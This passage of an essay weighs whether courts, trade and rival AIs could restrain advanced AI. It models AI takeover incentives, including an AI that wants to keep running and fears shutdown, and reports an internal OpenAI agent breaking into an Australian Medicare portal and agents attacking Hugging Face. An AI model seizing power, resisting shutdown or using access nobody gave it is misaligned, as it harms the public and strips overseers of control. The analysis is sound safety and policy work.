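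Byrnes concludes that some decent motives can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a certain way. He has more hope for pride that grows out of something a person already loves. For instance, someone who hates being confused may come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He fears that an AI that learned its values mainly by winning people's approval would learn to seem honest before it became honest.

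## Whether law, trade and rivals could restrain AI as they restrain people and companies

If nobody can be sure that an AI would stay decent after becoming stronger than everyone around it, people need some external way to restrain it. Supporters of the restraint version think society already has the restraints it needs. Not every bank clerk is honest, for example, but few empty the vault, because the police would probably catch them. On this view, an AI could be clever and thoroughly selfish, and people would still be safe as long as courts, customers and competitors could ensure that it lost more than it gained by behaving badly.

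### Staff who are cleverer than their boss

LeCun expects AI to resemble clever staff who leave the boss in charge because they do not want the job. But staff who do want it usually stay loyal too. They have a salary to lose and a reputation they will need to find other work. The boss can dismiss them, and a court can imprison them if they forge a signature.

An AI system has hardly any of this at stake. The law treats it as property, as the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The company that made the system owns all its working time and everything it earns, so the system has no wages to lose and no money to pay a fine. A model can get a bad reputation, but the company loses the customers.

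Dismissal looks more promising, because a developer can switch a model off or retrain it. But the threat deters misconduct only if good behaviour prevents dismissal, and developers also retire models that have behaved well. Suppose a model wants to keep running and thinks there is a 95 percent chance that its owner will soon replace it however it behaves. Misconduct then risks only the remaining 5 percent chance that it will keep running, so the threat is weak, as it is for an employee who knows the whole office will close next month.

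The comparison also leaves out staff who took over. Stalin was general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, a post his colleagues thought of as mostly office work, and he used it to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs.

The developer, unlike its AI, can lose income and reputation and be held legally liable. Law can therefore restrain an AI indirectly, much as it makes owners keep dangerous dogs on a lead. This works only as far as the developer can control the AI.

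### Why companies have not taken over

Companies pursue goals of their own too, and can do far more than any one person. Grace's corporate version of the argument for catastrophe goes roughly like this:

1. Corporations tend to pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want. One that only maximises revenue may serve people well until it has the power to harm them.
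3. Corporations can do much more than individuals, so they gain power and resources.
4. Corporations will therefore take control of the future from humans.

Hardly anybody believes the conclusion. Companies seek power, and this causes real problems, but their goals overlap enough with other people's that many are glad companies exist. Grace thinks that anyone who accepts the same argument about AI has to explain how AI differs from companies. One possible difference she suggests is that companies are made of humans, who can rein them in. Another is that companies may not be clever or consistent enough to do more harm.

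The main reason companies can be restrained is probably that they are made up of people. A chief executive who wanted to poison a city would need chemists, drivers and accountants, any of whom could refuse or call the police. A company also works at human speed, so a regulator can read its documents about as fast as its staff can write them.

A company also cannot combine its employees into one superior mind. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, over the internet, choosing their moves by vote. They lost, even though strong young players advised them. Large organisations are powerful mostly because they can do many things at once, whereas an advanced AI might also be better than any human at each of those things.

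Some corporations have been very dangerous when their overseers could not control them. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army while the parliament that was supposed to supervise it was months away by sea. This history supports the view that companies are tolerable because they are restrained from outside, but it also shows that this restraint can fail.

Companies may also come to employ fewer people. If instances of one model replace their chemists, drivers and accountants, few people will be left to refuse harmful orders. None of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face told a human about the attack.

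Grace makes another point that helps the restraint version. Society gets acceptable behaviour even from some quite evil people, because behaving worse would not be in their interest. So an AI's values don't have to match human values exactly, only closely enough for incentives to keep its behaviour acceptable. She thinks incentives would probably work for a narrower range of values in more capable creatures, but still for some range.

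### Contract rights for machines

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems something to lose. They expect advanced systems to have goals that conflict with ours to some degree, and they model the relationship as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, because a half-beaten enemy may strike back. The payoffs are illustrative:

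| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking yields a higher payoff whatever the other side does: 5,000 rather than 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 rather than 0 against a hostile one. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the players meet only once, because the winner leaves nobody who can retaliate.

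Several obvious remedies fail in this game. Threatening AIs with penalties achieves little if they already expect their owners to shut them down. Humans could promise never to switch the AIs off, but keeping that promise would leave humans worse off, so the AIs would expect them to break it later. The two sides could also sign a contract not to destroy each other, but after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

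However, courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them, as corporations already can. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than either could have won by a successful surprise attack.

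If an AI owns property, a court can also fine it in proportion to its offense. A court can bar an AI from a market, as it can disbar a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would use these penalties to enforce duties on AIs, such as not investing in weapons and not improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

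Even with these rights, a side that expects an attack should attack first. Let C be the total value of peaceful trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace is worth pC on average, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Peace is at least as good if

p ≥ 1,000 / (C − 4,000).

| Total value of trade (C) | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
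| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 2% |

Peace needs almost complete trust if trade is barely better than conquest, but it can survive a great deal of suspicion if trade is very profitable. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself build trust by showing the AIs that humans expect to gain from peace.

Both sides also need to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later payoffs for less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That holds only for very patient traders. If each trade counts δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never passes 3,000. With one trade a day, each side would have to value a payoff a year away at more than about 80 percent of the same payoff today. Thousands of trades a day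 would make this condition much easier to meet, but an AI that expected humans to repeal its rights within months would still be tempted to attack.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

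Owning property could help AIs grow strong enough to win a conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to weak systems, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which would win anyway. For the systems in between, they think conflict is nearly certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it, though the delayed conflict might be harder for people to win. This reply assumes that an AI without rights would attack. If Grace is right that seizing power would be a poor way to pursue most goals, many of these systems would be peaceful even without rights, and giving them wealth could add to the danger.

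In the model, victory also brings a fixed prize of 5,000. But an AI that could run farms, power stations and chip factories by itself would keep producing after it won. It would weigh trade with people against everything it could make without them, and might choose peace only if people still had something worth buying.

### What people would have left to sell

Salib and Goldstein answer that trade can continue even if AIs are better than humans at every task. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because she can earn $500 from legal work in the half-hour she saves. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, meaning she gives up less than Alice does by preparing one.

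Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so its main shortage is more likely to be of computer chips or energy. If it is short of chips, it can gain by paying people to do work that would otherwise use chip time, since people do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, so they compete with the AI if energy is what it lacks. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

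Even if chips are the scarce resource, comparative advantage guarantees only that some wage would benefit both sides. The wage may be tiny. Suppose that a person's day of work saves the AI h hours of chip time, and that an hour of chip time is worth w dollars in its best alternative use. The AI will pay at most hw for the day:

| Chip time saved (h) | Value of an hour (w) | Highest daily wage |
|---|---|---|
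| 2 hours | $100 | $200 |
| 6 minutes | $100 | $10 |
| 6 minutes | $2,000 | $200 |

If food and housing cost $40 a day, someone earning $10 a day gains from the trade but cannot live on that wage. Salib and Goldstein argue that a more capable AI would have more valuable uses for its chips, which could keep wages high and even make people immensely rich. But a more capable AI would also need less chip time for each job, and building more chips would make each hour of chip time less valuable. Nobody knows whether these effects would outweigh the first.

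American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but it was often worth less than the cost of their hay. People are in a better position because they own land, shares and power stations, and can vote for taxes that support those without work. They could live comfortably on the income from this property without selling any labour, provided that the AIs respected their ownership.

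Comparative advantage gives no such assurance, because the theory compares trade with no trade and leaves out robbery. Salib and Goldstein illustrate robbery with a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more. In general, if the AIs would win with probability q and war would destroy a share c, they will not accept less than q(1 − c) of the total. Humans can hope to keep at most the rest:

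| AIs' chance of winning (q) | Share destroyed (c) | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

Peace is still possible with a 2 percent share for humans, and 2 percent of an economy a hundred times larger would be twice what humanity has now. But as the AIs become certain to win and have less to lose by fighting, the share that humans can defend approaches zero, leaving humans like Hume's powerless creatures. People could give the AIs more to lose by threatening to destroy whatever they want. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would carry out this threat automatically after a takeover. It might deter an attack, but a false alarm would be disastrous.

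### Rivals that check one another, or make a deal

People may never face a single united AI. If several systems are about equally strong, each has reason to stop the others from taking over. European states often allied against any state that seemed about to dominate the continent, and small countries survived partly because their large neighbours did not want their rivals to take them.

Small countries have also disappeared because of such rivalries. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, and between 1772 and 1795 they preserved the balance of power among themselves by dividing up all of Poland.

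AIs might face the same choice. Suppose humans control 40 percent of the world's resources and two rival AIs control 30 percent each. Any two of the three can defeat the third. An AI gains 15 percentage points if it joins the humans and splits its rival's resources equally with them, but 20 if it joins its rival and splits the humans' resources equally. Humans can improve their chances by being more reliable allies than the other AI, or by controlling something that both AIs need, such as chip factories. But the AIs may find it easier to trust each other if they can inspect each other's programs.

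There may not be much rivalry between AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AGI will draw investment away from competing projects. They also treat copies that share goals and can coordinate as a single player. In the Hugging Face attack, instances of two different models worked together, but both models came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would do the same.

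Rivalry is more useful when people arrange it. A government could pay one company to search for faults in another's AI. The company under inspection should not pay for the search. Enron, an energy company, for example, paid its auditor large fees, and the auditor approved accounts that hid Enron's debts.

### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather keep AI from becoming so powerful that people have to bargain with it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People can let capability grow while limiting power. For example, an AI can forecast electricity demand without controlling the switches at the power station. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safe devices and giving a program only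 the access its task requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a badly behaved system in charge of something important, because it would first have failed at less important jobs. This is reassuring about error-prone systems, but less so about one that behaves well until it gets the important job. Competition can also push owners to give up control. The software company that doubled its output, for example, let nearly a third of its changes through without human review. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the cost of accidents to counter this pressure.

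Later in 2025 they wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems.

Limiting an AI's power by limiting its access works only if the AI cannot get access that nobody gave it.

### The Medicare files

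In June 2026 an OpenAI agent did get such access, on a small scale. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

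The agent had no account or password. It got the server to run instructions sent through the public page, and used this to read some internal program files and settings and to create a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

The discovery took much longer than the break-in:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
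| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. So the victim's chance of detecting the intrusion was apparently close to zero, but deterrence in a repeated prisoner's dilemma requires some chance of detection. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI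 had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

Detection has since improved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. But the victims still depended on OpenAI to tell them.

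Kwon also answered publicly for the Medicare breach. On 6 October he apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and said OpenAI's response had not been good enough. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A separate Senate inquiry had also asked Altman and Amodei to testify, Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

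The legal consequences seem to have been slight. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these claims need some caution. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches.

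The Australian government announced in November that it would make reporting compulsory and set up a regulator that could impose large penalties. It planned to introduce the legislation in 2027. It is also considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI. These measures all target developers, which have money and reputations to lose, and would give them more reason to control their agents. They would do little about an agent that had escaped its developer's control. Salib and Goldstein argue that laws designed to hold humans accountable will fail when AIs can operate without human oversight.

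Head Topics reports that companies that promptly disclose incidents can expect some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because without that protection a company facing a heavy fine would have good reason to keep quiet about a breach only it had noticed.
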